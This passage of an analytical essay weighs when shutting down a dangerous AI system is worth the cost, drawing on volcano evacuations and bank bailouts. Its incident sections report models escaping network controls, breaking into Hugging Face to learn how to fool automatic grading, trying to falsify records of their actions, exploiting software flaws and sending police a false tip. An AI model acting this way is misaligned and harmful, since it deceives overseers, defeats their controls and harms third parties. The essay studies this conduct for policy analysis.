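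### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the system causes a catastrophe if nobody stops it, and L the loss if it does. A shutdown costs C whether or not the danger is real. It may fail, so let e be the probability that it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

If the official leaves the system on, the expected loss is pL. If she shuts it down, she pays C for certain, and a catastrophe still follows with probability p(1 − e). Shutting down is better when

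C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to p × e × L > C. Dividing both sides by eL gives the threshold:

p > C/(eL)

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, about 9% of a year's world output, and the shutdown has an 80% chance of preventing it. Then eL is $8 trillion. If the shutdown costs $20 billion, the threshold is 0.25%. If it costs $2 trillion, the threshold is 25%. An official who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% should order the first shutdown and refuse the second.

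The one-day regional blackout, priced earlier at $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion, would have a threshold below 0.05%. Stix and colleagues put the cost of a depression at $16.7 trillion, which is more than the catastrophe itself would cost. A shutdown that caused a depression would therefore not be justified even if the catastrophe were certain.

The rule treats a certain loss of $20 billion as being as bad as a 1-in-500 chance of losing $10 trillion. Most people would pay extra to avoid the ruinous outcome, so the true threshold for them is lower. Errors in C are a bigger practical problem, because they change the threshold by the same proportion. The German gas forecasts of 2022 ranged from 0.5% to 12% of GDP, so thresholds based on them would have differed by a factor of 24.

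### Weather and volcano warnings

Weather forecasters use a simpler version of this rule, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. When ice is possible, a road authority can pay C to grit the roads or risk a loss of L from accidents. It should grit when the probability of ice exceeds C/L. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss and is therefore worth taking when the forecast probability is above 10%. This rule is the shutdown formula with e equal to 1, because the precaution always works.

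A road authority that follows the rule will often grit roads that would have stayed clear. When the forecast probability is just above 10%, this will happen about nine times out of ten, and the authority will still have been right to grit. Similarly, an official who shuts down an AI system at a probability of 5% will most likely have stopped something harmless. But the road authority makes its decision dozens of times each winter and can show from its records that the policy is worthwhile, while hardly any official will order enough AI shutdowns to have such records.

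Volcano evacuations are a closer comparison to an AI shutdown because they are rare and very expensive. *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions* (Woo, 2008) weighs the expense of a mass evacuation against the deaths that could follow if officials order it late or not at all. *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) combines this approach with eruption forecasts for Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei in Italy.

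*Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (2023) expresses the comparison as a break-even probability. For a New Zealand volcanic field, *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* gives these thresholds:

| Value placed on a life | One-month evacuation | Three-month evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| NZ$4.46 million | 0.28% | 0.83% |
| NZ$1.8 million | 0.68% | 2.05% |

As the formula predicts, an evacuation three times as long has a threshold three times as high. The thresholds are also so low that officials who followed them would evacuate people for a month when the odds against any volcanic impact were more than 100 to 1.

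Officials can err by ordering a costly precaution that proves unnecessary or by reassuring people who are in danger, and both have happened. In 1976, according to Longreads, 72,000 people on Guadeloupe had to leave their homes for three to nine months, but no major eruption came. In 2009, an earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed more than 300 people, and some victims' families blame an official's reassuring statements for persuading their relatives to stay indoors.

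People know less about p than about the other three quantities in the formula. Volcanologists have instruments and a record of past eruptions, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and Stix and colleagues decline to estimate how likely any of their scenarios is.

### If the catastrophe is extinction

A $10 trillion loss is far smaller than the outcome some researchers fear most. Stix and colleagues distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which people could still contain at great cost, from "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million, less than half the higher New Zealand figure, L is $8,000 trillion. With e still at 0.8, the threshold for a $2 trillion shutdown falls from 25% to 0.03%, and the threshold for a shutdown that causes a $16.7 trillion depression is 0.26%. Counting the people who would never be born lowers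 these thresholds further.

If extinction is a real possibility, almost no finite cost should deter officials from a shutdown. This is a serious objection to the idea that shutdowns fail because they are too expensive. A high cost cannot by itself explain why someone who sees a substantial risk of extinction would leave a system running, so there must be another reason.

The most obvious explanation is that the people in charge think p, the chance of extinction, is tiny. An official who puts that chance at one in a million for a particular model would expect a shutdown to prevent $6.4 billion of harm. She might spend $5 billion on it but not $2 trillion. But nobody can measure probabilities that small, and acting on them leads to strange results. People can also imagine a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from a virus laboratory, or from switching off an AI that might have helped to stop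 the next pandemic. It is reasonable to disregard risks below some minimum, but then the choice of minimum determines the decision, and an official who dislikes shutdowns can always set it just above whatever risk the current evidence supports.

#### Rival developers

A shutdown may also achieve little because other companies or countries would continue developing AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that removing any one company would slow AI development by less than 10%. Even that estimate assumes the company could keep its researchers and computers idle. They would more probably move to competitors, making the leading project stronger.

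A 10% slowdown does not mean a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe, but suppose e falls to 0.05. In the $10 trillion example, the threshold for a $20 billion shutdown rises from 0.25% to 4%, and a $2 trillion shutdown is never worthwhile. In the extinction example, the threshold for a $2 trillion shutdown is still only 0.5%. Low effectiveness therefore weakens the extinction argument, but e would have to be close to zero or negative to defeat it. It could be negative if the most careful developer stopped and a reckless one took the lead.

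Executives who cite their rivals as a reason against a shutdown have a good argument if the whole industry is building systems that nobody can control, because one company's withdrawal then changes very little. The argument is poor if one model has a fault that its competitors lack, since switching that model off removes the danger whatever anyone else does.

If everyone stopped together, e would be much higher. In July 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, thinks the letter's main use is to show each American company that the others would also be willing to stop. He expects an agreement with China to be much harder, because each country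 would suspect the other of cheating. Such an agreement would require technical means of checking compliance, which are possible but difficult to design.

#### Deaths from the shutdown, and who pays

Some shutdowns would kill people, for instance by disrupting hospitals. If a shutdown would cause 10,000 deaths but prevent a disaster that would cause 100,000, the threshold is 12.5%, with e at 0.8 and counting only lives. If the disaster would kill everyone, the threshold is about one in 640,000. Deaths from the shutdown are therefore a strong reason to hesitate when the catastrophe is limited, but they hardly affect the calculation when it is extinction. They may still deter an official, who would be causing nearly certain deaths to prevent something that may never happen.

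A shutdown could conceivably bring its own risk of extinction, q, for example if states bombed each other's data centres and the war turned nuclear. Money then becomes almost irrelevant, and the main question is whether q is greater than p × e. If p is 1% and e is 0.05, a shutdown does more harm than good when q is above 0.05%.

Finally, the people who decide may bear much of C and little of L. The shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion in a catastrophe that costs the world $10 trillion. If they would bear the full cost of a $20 billion shutdown, their threshold is 2.5%, ten times society's. Officials also have career reasons to hesitate.

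Executives and the public can still disagree about a shutdown when the risk is extinction, even though the executives would die too. A purely selfish executive weighs his whole financial loss against only his own life. If he would pay at most $1 billion to escape certain death, and the shutdown would cost him $50 million, he will want the probability of extinction to be above 5% before he agrees to it. Better tests of the model might settle a disagreement about that probability, but they would not make him care about the other 8 billion people.

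### Waiting for better evidence

An official who is unsure can often learn more by waiting, and if the danger turns out to be imaginary, she avoids the whole cost of a shutdown.

Suppose that L is $10 trillion and e is 0.8, as before, and that a shutdown today would cost $300 billion. The threshold is 3.75%. Experts put the danger at 5%, so acting now would prevent $400 billion of expected harm for $300 billion, a net gain of $100 billion. However, a year-long study is about to begin. It has a one-in-five chance of raising the estimate to 21% and a four-in-five chance of lowering it to 1%. (The average is still 5%. If the experts expected the study to push their estimate up, they should raise it now.)

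If the cost stays at $300 billion, waiting is the better choice. A shutdown after a worrying result would prevent $1.68 trillion of expected harm, for a net gain of $1.38 trillion. The chance of a worrying result is one in five, so waiting is worth $276 billion on average.

If so many firms come to rely on the system during the year that a shutdown would cost $2 trillion, the threshold rises to 25%, and even the worrying result falls short of it. The official will then leave the system on no matter what the study finds, and by waiting she has lost the $100 billion she could have gained by acting at once. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the cost will still be below $1.18 trillion when the results arrive.

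When the cost of a shutdown is rising, an official can have sensible reasons to wait for more evidence and, a year later, to decline to act. The second decision would be correct given the costs at that point. Her mistake was in the first decision, when she considered how much the evidence would improve but not how much the cost would rise. The usual case for patience makes the same mistake, because it assumes that the decision will be better informed later and no harder.

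The example also makes two unsafe assumptions, that no catastrophe happens during the year and that the shutdown would work as well at the end of it. *Assessing the effectiveness and the economic impact of evacuation* (Bonadonna et al., 2022) notes that the time people need to act on an order can make an evacuation much less effective, so officials who wait until lava is flowing may save few people. Waiting is risky in the same way when an AI is copying itself to new machines.

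Delaying a pause could sometimes make it more useful. Astral Codex Ten describes an argument from 2023 that developers should save any pause until AI was good enough to help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because even six months might then achieve a lot. The post accepts the argument but notes that AI will always be more helpful next year, so the same reasoning would justify waiting every year until it is too late. It favours starting negotiations well before anyone is ready to stop, because a coordinated slowdown would take a long time to negotiate.

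### When dependence outpaces the evidence

The cost of a shutdown can grow faster than the evidence for one, even if nobody decides to wait. In this invented example, each year the estimated probability of catastrophe doubles as the evidence becomes more worrying, and the cost of a shutdown triples as more work comes to depend on the system. L is still $10 trillion and e is 0.8.

| Year | Probability of catastrophe | Cost of a shutdown | Shutdown threshold | Worth shutting down? |
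|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | $20 billion | 0.25% | Yes |
| 1 | 1% | $60 billion | 0.75% | Yes |
| 2 | 2% | $180 billion | 2.25% | No |
| 3 | 4% | $540 billion | 6.75% | No |
| 4 | 8% | $1.62 trillion | 20.25% | No |

The probability of the danger rises 16-fold between year 0 and year 4, from 0.5% to 8%, yet the case for a shutdown becomes much weaker. The best time to act was year 0, although anyone proposing a shutdown then would have sounded alarmist.

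The result depends on the growth rates, which nobody has measured. It also holds L constant, although a system that runs more of the economy can presumably do more damage. If L grew by half each year while p doubled, pL would triple each year, as fast as C, and a shutdown would remain worthwhile. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI into more critical work, which would probably raise both C and L. The table shows how dependence could make a shutdown no longer worthwhile, but we would need better statistics on C and L to tell whether this is happening.

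### The breach of July 2026

Two incidents in 2026 gave people real evidence to argue about. The first began when OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited.

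OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop. In late May, one of its teams noticed models reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. In early July, the models' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. Staff began stopping the tests only after another alert on 19 July. The company has since conceded that some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response.

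This delay happened because the staff did not understand what they were seeing and so underestimated the danger, not because stopping would have been expensive. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the problem in early July did not know the significance of what the other team had observed in May. Stopping an internal test mostly inconveniences researchers. If it would have cost $1 million, and the models might have caused $1 billion of damage, stopping would have been justified if the chance of that damage was above about 0.1%. The breach is therefore poor evidence that expensive shutdowns get blocked, but it shows that even an inexpensive one can come three weeks late.

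Observers drew very different conclusions from the breach. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, blames a careless company. He argues that the models were taking a hacking test, so their hacking is unsurprising and most people have little to worry about. He is right about the test, but his reassurance doesn't follow. If competition makes developers careless with systems this capable, that carelessness adds to the probability of a catastrophe. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes readers who dismissed the breach as a marketing stunt, which is hard to believe because law enforcement got involved.

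Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the breach a wake-up call about loss of control in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate it for METR, found with her colleagues that many copies of the models had cooperated without permission and had tried to falsify records of what they did. They also found that the models broke in mostly to learn how to fool the automatic marking. The models could already work out the test answers, which early reports said they had broken in to steal. Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer. She was judging how far the models' behaviour had moved towards a takeover, not the probability of one, so an official could not use her figure as p.

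*Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* falls between these camps. It attributes the breach to models that pursue a high score regardless of instructions or side effects, and it sees no sign that they had a hidden long-term plan. Such models are less frightening than schemers, partly because they care little about getting caught afterwards and are therefore likely to cause more incidents that warn people. The post still expects models like these to threaten human control once they are capable enough.

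Part of the disagreement is over what a mild first incident implies. Astral Codex Ten criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for finding the limited damage reassuring, and compares this to judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge. The comparison is fair if models keep improving, because the limited damage is much weaker evidence of what their successors could do than of what these models did in this test.

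The same breach could justify a shutdown for one person and not for another. Suppose two officials both start with a 1% probability of catastrophe, and the threshold for ordering a shutdown is 2%. One thinks such a breach is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Her odds triple from 1:99 to 3:99, and her estimate rises to about 2.9%. The other agrees with Newport that a careless company would have had such an accident in either world, so he stays at 1%. Only she should order the shutdown, though they agree on the facts of the breach. A third official who shared her reasoning but started at 0.1% would reach only 0.3%.

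The companies responded with measures much cheaper than a full shutdown. OpenAI locked away the research model that had done most of the hacking, and it delayed some training and the release of its next major model. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies had slowed or paused some work but neither was stopping. OpenAI had promised in its safety policy to "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking abilities until it had adequate safeguards. The company did not answer when Platformer asked whether that promise now applied. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week seeking a quick release for its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

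Some members of Congress concluded that the companies should not be the only ones deciding on shutdowns. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported a bill that would let the government order them.

### Anthropic's October report

In July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that the models seemed to be pursuing their assigned tests rather than goals of their own, and that one stopped after identifying its target as unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic later found that its models had tended to ignore or misread signs that they were on the real internet, and would take harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

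On 9 October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the message as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

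Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, instead of stopping. A gap in the instructions could explain the false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the company had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Such a gap does not explain other cases in the same report, in which models exploited software flaws or got around restrictions on data that cost money. The police said that technology companies must prevent such submissions, and called the delay unacceptable.

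The delay matters more to the shutdown threshold than the tip does. For 81 days, anyone estimating the danger from known incidents was missing this one and could not tell how many others they were missing. A count of known incidents is only a minimum, and it is most out of date for the newest models. Meanwhile, people keep adopting the system, which makes a shutdown more costly. If the cost tripled every year, as in the table, it would rise by about 28% in 81 days.

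After the report, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This made the tests less realistic, but customers lost nothing. A few embarrassing incidents were enough to justify a step with such limited consequences, but the company would have needed far more evidence to justify withdrawing Claude from the businesses that use it every day.

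## Why regulators rescue banks they have the power to close

Bank regulators have long had the kind of power over banks that some members of Congress now want over AI. They can close a failing bank and have closed many, but with the largest banks they usually look for a way to keep the business going. A firm is called too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that the government rescues it.

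### Continental Illinois

In 1984 Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, was the seventh largest in the United States. It had grown fast by lending to companies, and had bought about $1 billion of oil and gas loans from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982. State law prevented it from opening branches, so it had few ordinary savers and borrowed mainly from large investors. Insured deposits made up only about 15% of what it owed, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*. The other creditors stood to lose money if the bank failed, so they had good reason to withdraw their money early.

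In May, rumours of bankruptcy started a run on Continental, as creditors hurried to withdraw their money before it was gone. The bank lost about 30% of its funding in ten days, and a $4.5 billion loan from 16 other banks did not stop the run. Regulators then arranged $2 billion of new capital. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) promised to protect all depositors and general creditors, although its insurance normally covered only up to $100,000. After two months without finding a buyer, the FDIC agreed to take an 80% stake in Continental's parent company. The rescue eventually cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion.

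The regulators mainly feared that Continental's failure would harm other banks. Continental provided services to hundreds of smaller banks, and at least 180 had a lot of money at stake in it. Economists who later studied bank share prices found mostly weak evidence that investors expected the trouble to spread. The regulators may therefore have overestimated the danger, but they had only days to decide.

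C. T. Conover, whose office supervised Continental, told Congress that "we don't have a way right now" to handle the failure of the largest banks. He had the authority to close them, but he knew of no way to do it that he thought the economy could withstand. A congressman replied that the country had a new kind of bank, "too big to fail", and the phrase caught on. The Cleveland Fed's *Origins of Too Big to Fail* (2017) describes three similar earlier bailouts, between 1972 and 1980.

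The phrase "too big to fail" is slightly misleading, because Continental's shareholders lost their investments and its top managers lost their jobs. The R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the rescue a bailout of the bank's creditors. The FDIC's *Continental Illinois and “Too Big to Fail”* proposes "too big to liquidate" as a more accurate term. It also reports that between 1986 and 1991, failed banks averaged about $65 million in assets when the FDIC paid off only the insured depositors, and about $200 million when it arranged a sale or other assistance that protected everyone's deposits. Fear of wider damage may explain only part of that gap, since larger banks are also easier to sell.

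### Lehman Brothers and AIG

In September 2008, American officials let one financial giant, the investment bank Lehman Brothers, go bankrupt and rescued another, the insurance company AIG, the next day. Lehman ran out of cash when its lenders stopped renewing short-term loans. Officials tried and failed to arrange a sale over the weekend, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent to AIG, and the Treasury received 79.9% of the company in return. That afternoon a money market fund, which people used much like a savings account, announced losses on Lehman's debt. Weinberg recounts in *Support for Specific Institutions* that investors pulled out of similar funds until the Treasury offered to guarantee them.

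Federal Reserve officials have long said that they had no legal authority to save Lehman because it didn't have enough collateral for a loan. Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, disputes this. He estimates that Lehman needed about $88 billion to keep going for weeks or months, and that it had at least $131 billion of assets that qualified as collateral under an existing Federal Reserve programme. He also found no sign in the records that officials had examined the collateral, or worried about the law, before the bankruptcy. In his view the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, made the decision. Critics had attacked Paulson for earlier rescues, and he ruled out another, saying "I can't be Mr. Bailout". Ball thinks officials also underestimated the damage the bankruptcy would do.

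Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* questions whether Lehman was solvent, whether the Federal Reserve could lend to an insolvent firm, and whether a loan would have limited the crisis. Lehman was certainly close to insolvency, and even Ball's estimate of its net worth ranges from minus $2 billion to plus $13 billion. Ball has stronger evidence about what officials discussed than anyone has about what a rescue would have achieved.

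Lehman's failure shows that officials will sometimes let a very large firm fail, but Ball notes that it was the only large financial institution to file for bankruptcy in that crisis.

### A promise that is hard to keep

If a government announced that it would never rescue a bank, banks would take more care, provided they believed it. But once a large bank is failing, a rescue may do less harm than keeping the promise. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one when the government has to carry it out.

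Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate the problem with a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody lived. If people knew that the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they expect it to protect them once enough houses stand on the plain, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. This happens without anyone being short-sighted or corrupt, because the dams are the right choice once the houses exist. Only a law against building on the plain would have prevented both the houses and the dams.

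Chari and Kehoe (2009), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency and Optimal Regulation*, apply the idea of time inconsistency to failing firms. In their model, the threat of bankruptcy makes managers work harder, but bankruptcy itself wastes some of what the firm could have produced. Once the managers have done their work, well or badly, everybody would gain by avoiding bankruptcy.

The figures in this example are invented. In the first period, a bank's managers decide whether to check its loans carefully. Careful checking takes effort that they would pay $10 million to avoid, and lowers the chance that the bank fails from 20% to 5%. In the second period, if the bank has failed, the government decides whether to close it, which costs the public $30 billion, or rescue it, which costs $10 billion. Managers who lose their jobs lose $100 million.

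If the managers expect closure, checking costs them $10 million in effort plus a 5% chance of losing $100 million, or $15 million on average. Not checking costs them $20 million, so they check. If they expect a rescue that leaves them in their jobs, not checking costs them nothing, so they don't check.

| What managers expect | Do they check? | Chance of failure | Cost of a failure | Average cost to the public |
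|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Yes | 5% | $30 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Rescue, managers stay | No | 20% | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Rescue, managers dismissed | Yes | 5% | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |

Without dismissal, announcing closure is better than announcing a rescue. But once a bank has failed, the government rescues it, because a rescue costs $10 billion and closure costs $30 billion. The managers foresee this and stop checking, so the public pays $2 billion on average instead of $1.5 billion.

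A rescue that dismisses the managers works best in this example, and Continental's rescue was roughly of this kind. But the example leaves out the creditors. If they expect the government to protect them in full, they have no reason to check how carefully a bank lends, and they may lend to a reckless one at low interest rates.

Chari and Kehoe think it unrealistic to tell governments not to rescue firms, because even a well-meaning government cannot bind itself to refuse. They would instead regulate firms beforehand, by capping managers' pay or limiting how much firms borrow. The published version, *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (2016), finds that the power to rewrite a failing firm's contracts improves on bailouts, but that governments should also limit borrowing and tax firms according to their size.

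### Why banks take the same risks

A bank that gambles alone may still fear closure, because officials can let one bank fail. It is less likely to be closed if its rivals are gambling too. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, point out that some rescue measures, such as cutting interest rates, affect the whole economy. Much of their cost is the same whether they save one bank or twenty, so officials use them only when many banks are in trouble.

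Suppose there are ten banks, each failure costs the economy $3 billion, and a rescue costs $20 billion however many banks need it. Officials let six failing banks close, because the damage is $18 billion, but they rescue seven, because the damage would be $21 billion. Each bank has a 10% chance of failing. If their risks are unrelated, the chance that seven or more fail together is about one in 110,000, so a failing bank can expect to close. If all ten make the same bet, any failure includes all of them, and officials are certain to rescue them.

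In Farhi and Tirole's model, each bank therefore has a reason to copy the others even if their bet is no more profitable than its own. Each bank that joins makes a rescue more likely, which gives the rest more reason to follow. Splitting large banks into small ones achieves nothing in the model, because the small banks can make the same bet. Farhi and Tirole recommend making banks hold more assets they can quickly turn into cash, starting with the banks officials would be most tempted to save.

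Large banks shared a weakness before the 2008 crisis. In January 2007, a type of short-term borrowing that investors later refused to renew equaled 77% of Citibank's equity and 201% of ABN Amro's. These figures are consistent with the theory but do not confirm it, since banks may copy one another simply because a business looks profitable.

### Closing a bank without stopping its services

After 2008, governments tried to make closing a bank less damaging, so that they would be more willing to do it. They developed rules for resolution, in which a failing bank's essential services continue while its shareholders and some of its creditors take the losses. The G20 group of large economies endorsed an international standard for resolution in 2011. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a special process for large financial firms and required large banks to write plans for their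 own resolution, known as "living wills".

The losses have to fall on someone who can bear them without starting a run. Regulators therefore make the largest banks issue bonds that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares, a step called a bail-in. Take a bank with $100 billion of assets, funded by $85 billion of deposits, $10 billion of these bonds and $5 billion from shareholders. If it loses $7 billion, the shareholders lose their whole $5 billion and the bondholders lose $2 billion. The authorities turn the other $8 billion of bonds into shares, which makes the bondholders the bank's new owners. The depositors lose nothing, because the bank still has $93 billion of assets, enough to cover their $85 billion and leave $8 billion of capital.

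A threat to do this should be easier to believe than a threat to close the bank outright, because carrying it out would harm the public less. In March 2023, the Swiss authorities had the chance to do it to Credit Suisse, one of the world's largest banks.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse had suffered years of scandals, losses and management changes. In October 2022, as rumours about its finances spread on social media, customers withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. (A franc was worth slightly more than a dollar.) The bank had 230 billion francs of assets it could easily sell, and it survived.

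The authorities had already begun preparing for Credit Suisse's failure. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central bankers, regulators and finance officials, reviewed the episode in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), which describes frequent meetings from the summer of 2022 between the Swiss regulator, FINMA, and its foreign counterparts. FINMA valued the bank twice and calculated that a full bail-in would leave it with core capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, roughly three times the ratio the bank had reported at the end of 2022. The legal documents were nearly final, and the foreign authorities said they were ready. FINMA had given the bank full marks for its resolution planning a few months before the rescue, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

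In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed in California, and depositors at other banks became nervous. Credit Suisse postponed its annual report, and a large shareholder publicly ruled out investing more. On 15 March the bank asked the Swiss central bank for emergency money. By Sunday 19 March, FINMA considered Credit Suisse unable to continue because it was running out of cash, even though its capital still met the legal requirements.

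The authorities could resolve Credit Suisse under the prepared plan, take it into public ownership, or arrange a merger with its rival UBS. A separate emergency plan would have protected the bank's essential Swiss business but would probably have bankrupted the parent bank, according to Homburger's *Deep Dive Parent Bank Resolution Planning* (2025). The authorities chose the merger. The central bank offered the two banks up to 250 billion francs in credit, 100 billion of it guaranteed by the government, and the government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses. Holders of 16 billion francs of special bonds lost their entire investment, while shareholders, who normally lose their money first, kept part of theirs.

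The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said she had little choice given the possible economic damage. She was unwilling to experiment by making Switzerland the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). The authorities also doubted that the prepared plan would restore confidence. A government-appointed expert group agreed that a merger was simpler and calmed people faster. *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), by the Expert Group on Banking Stability, adds that turning the bonds into shares carried its own risks.

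It was reasonable to doubt that resolution would restore confidence. A bail-in mainly supplies capital, and Credit Suisse had enough capital. Its problem was that customers had stopped trusting its managers. Resolution would also have involved public money, since the central bank would have had to lend heavily, with a government guarantee, under all three options.

The Financial Stability Board concluded that resolution had been "executable", and that the international system was sound because it had given the Swiss an alternative. The Expert Group was less sure, and left open whether the plan could have worked or whether officials had judged it unrealistic or too risky. The board's members had designed the system under review, so they had a reason to be generous. It is also odd to count a plan as a success when it was ready but went unused. Urban Angehrn, then head of the Swiss regulator,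 claimed less in a statement from FINMA (2023), saying that the plans gave the authorities options that had not existed ten years earlier. FINMA would have imposed resolution that Sunday if the merger talks had failed.

The rescue turned out to be cheap for the state, which had earned about 200 million francs from its guarantees by the time UBS gave them up in August 2023. But it may cause bigger problems later. UBS is now the only global bank based in Switzerland and has more political weight than before. If it fails, there will be no other large Swiss bank to buy it.

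American regulators did resolve three sizeable banks that spring, including Silicon Valley Bank, although they had few plans for them and very little time. They used temporary "bridge" banks to keep services running, and did not bail out shareholders or unsecured creditors. At two of the banks they protected all deposits, even those above the insurance limit. These banks were much smaller and simpler than Credit Suisse, which must have made the decision easier. Experience probably helped too, because the FDIC had handled well over a thousand failing banks since 1980, while the Swiss would have been the first to try resolution on a global bank.

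### Who gets the blame

Officials care about their careers as well as the public interest, and the time-inconsistency argument leaves their careers out. Closing a bank does immediate harm that everyone can trace to the person who ordered it, while the harm from waiting comes later, if at all, and many people share responsibility for it.

In 1982, two years before the run on Continental, Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker privately urged the bank's directors to change its managers and its lending, according to the FDIC's history of the bank. As FDIC chairman William Isaac remembered it, the directors answered that this would be the end of the bank and "you will be to blame". The regulators did not insist. Isaac said "it takes real gumption" to accept that responsibility when nobody knows what will happen. Another Federal Reserve official remarked that nobody would have accepted tough treatment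 of the bank earlier, when it was growing and making good money.

Blame can also change the shutdown threshold from the previous section. For a $20 billion shutdown with an 80% chance of preventing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the threshold was 0.25%. Suppose an official expects people to blame her for all the harm from the shutdown, but only a fifth of the harm from a catastrophe she could have prevented. If she wants to minimise blame, her threshold is five times as high, or 1.25%. Nobody has measured these shares, and they will differ from case to case.

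Paulson's remark about "Mr. Bailout" shows that fear of blame can also discourage a rescue. He had already been blamed for rescuing firms, so letting one fail looked safer to him. Officials seem to fear blame most for actions the public can see. Bank rescues and closures are both visible. An AI shutdown would also make the news quickly, but a decision to leave a system running might not even be recorded.

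### The money invested in AI

Politicians are now arguing about whether AI companies are too big to fail in the ordinary financial sense. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Democratic senator Schiff (2026) warns that companies are paying for the AI boom with opaque debt from a shrinking number of lenders, while their spare cash declines. The warning came during a slump in AI shares. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record.

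A bank's debt is more likely than its share price to lead regulators to rescue it. When a bank fails, its shareholders become poorer, but its lenders may be unable to pay their own debts. Lehman's failure spread to money market funds this way.

The dispute over government support became heated in late 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested a federal "backstop" for the company's data centre debt. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking one. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from the political group The People United, says that OpenAI has also asked the White House for tax credits and loans and proposed giving the government a multibillion-dollar stake in the company. According to the letter, President Trump called such stakes "a beautiful thing".

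Opposition to government financial support for AI companies comes from both left and right. *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) urges Democrats to refuse to bail out the industry. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (Sherer) argues that policymakers should prepare now to resist the bailout demands that would follow a crash. *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026), published in a conservative magazine, objects that government stakes would concentrate power in Washington.

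Schiff wants Congress to declare that taxpayers will not rescue AI companies. Chari and Kehoe distrust this kind of promise because it is time-inconsistent. Congress can easily make it today, but would be under great pressure to break it if a default threatened the banks. Limits on the companies' borrowing would make the promise easier to keep, because a default would then do less damage.

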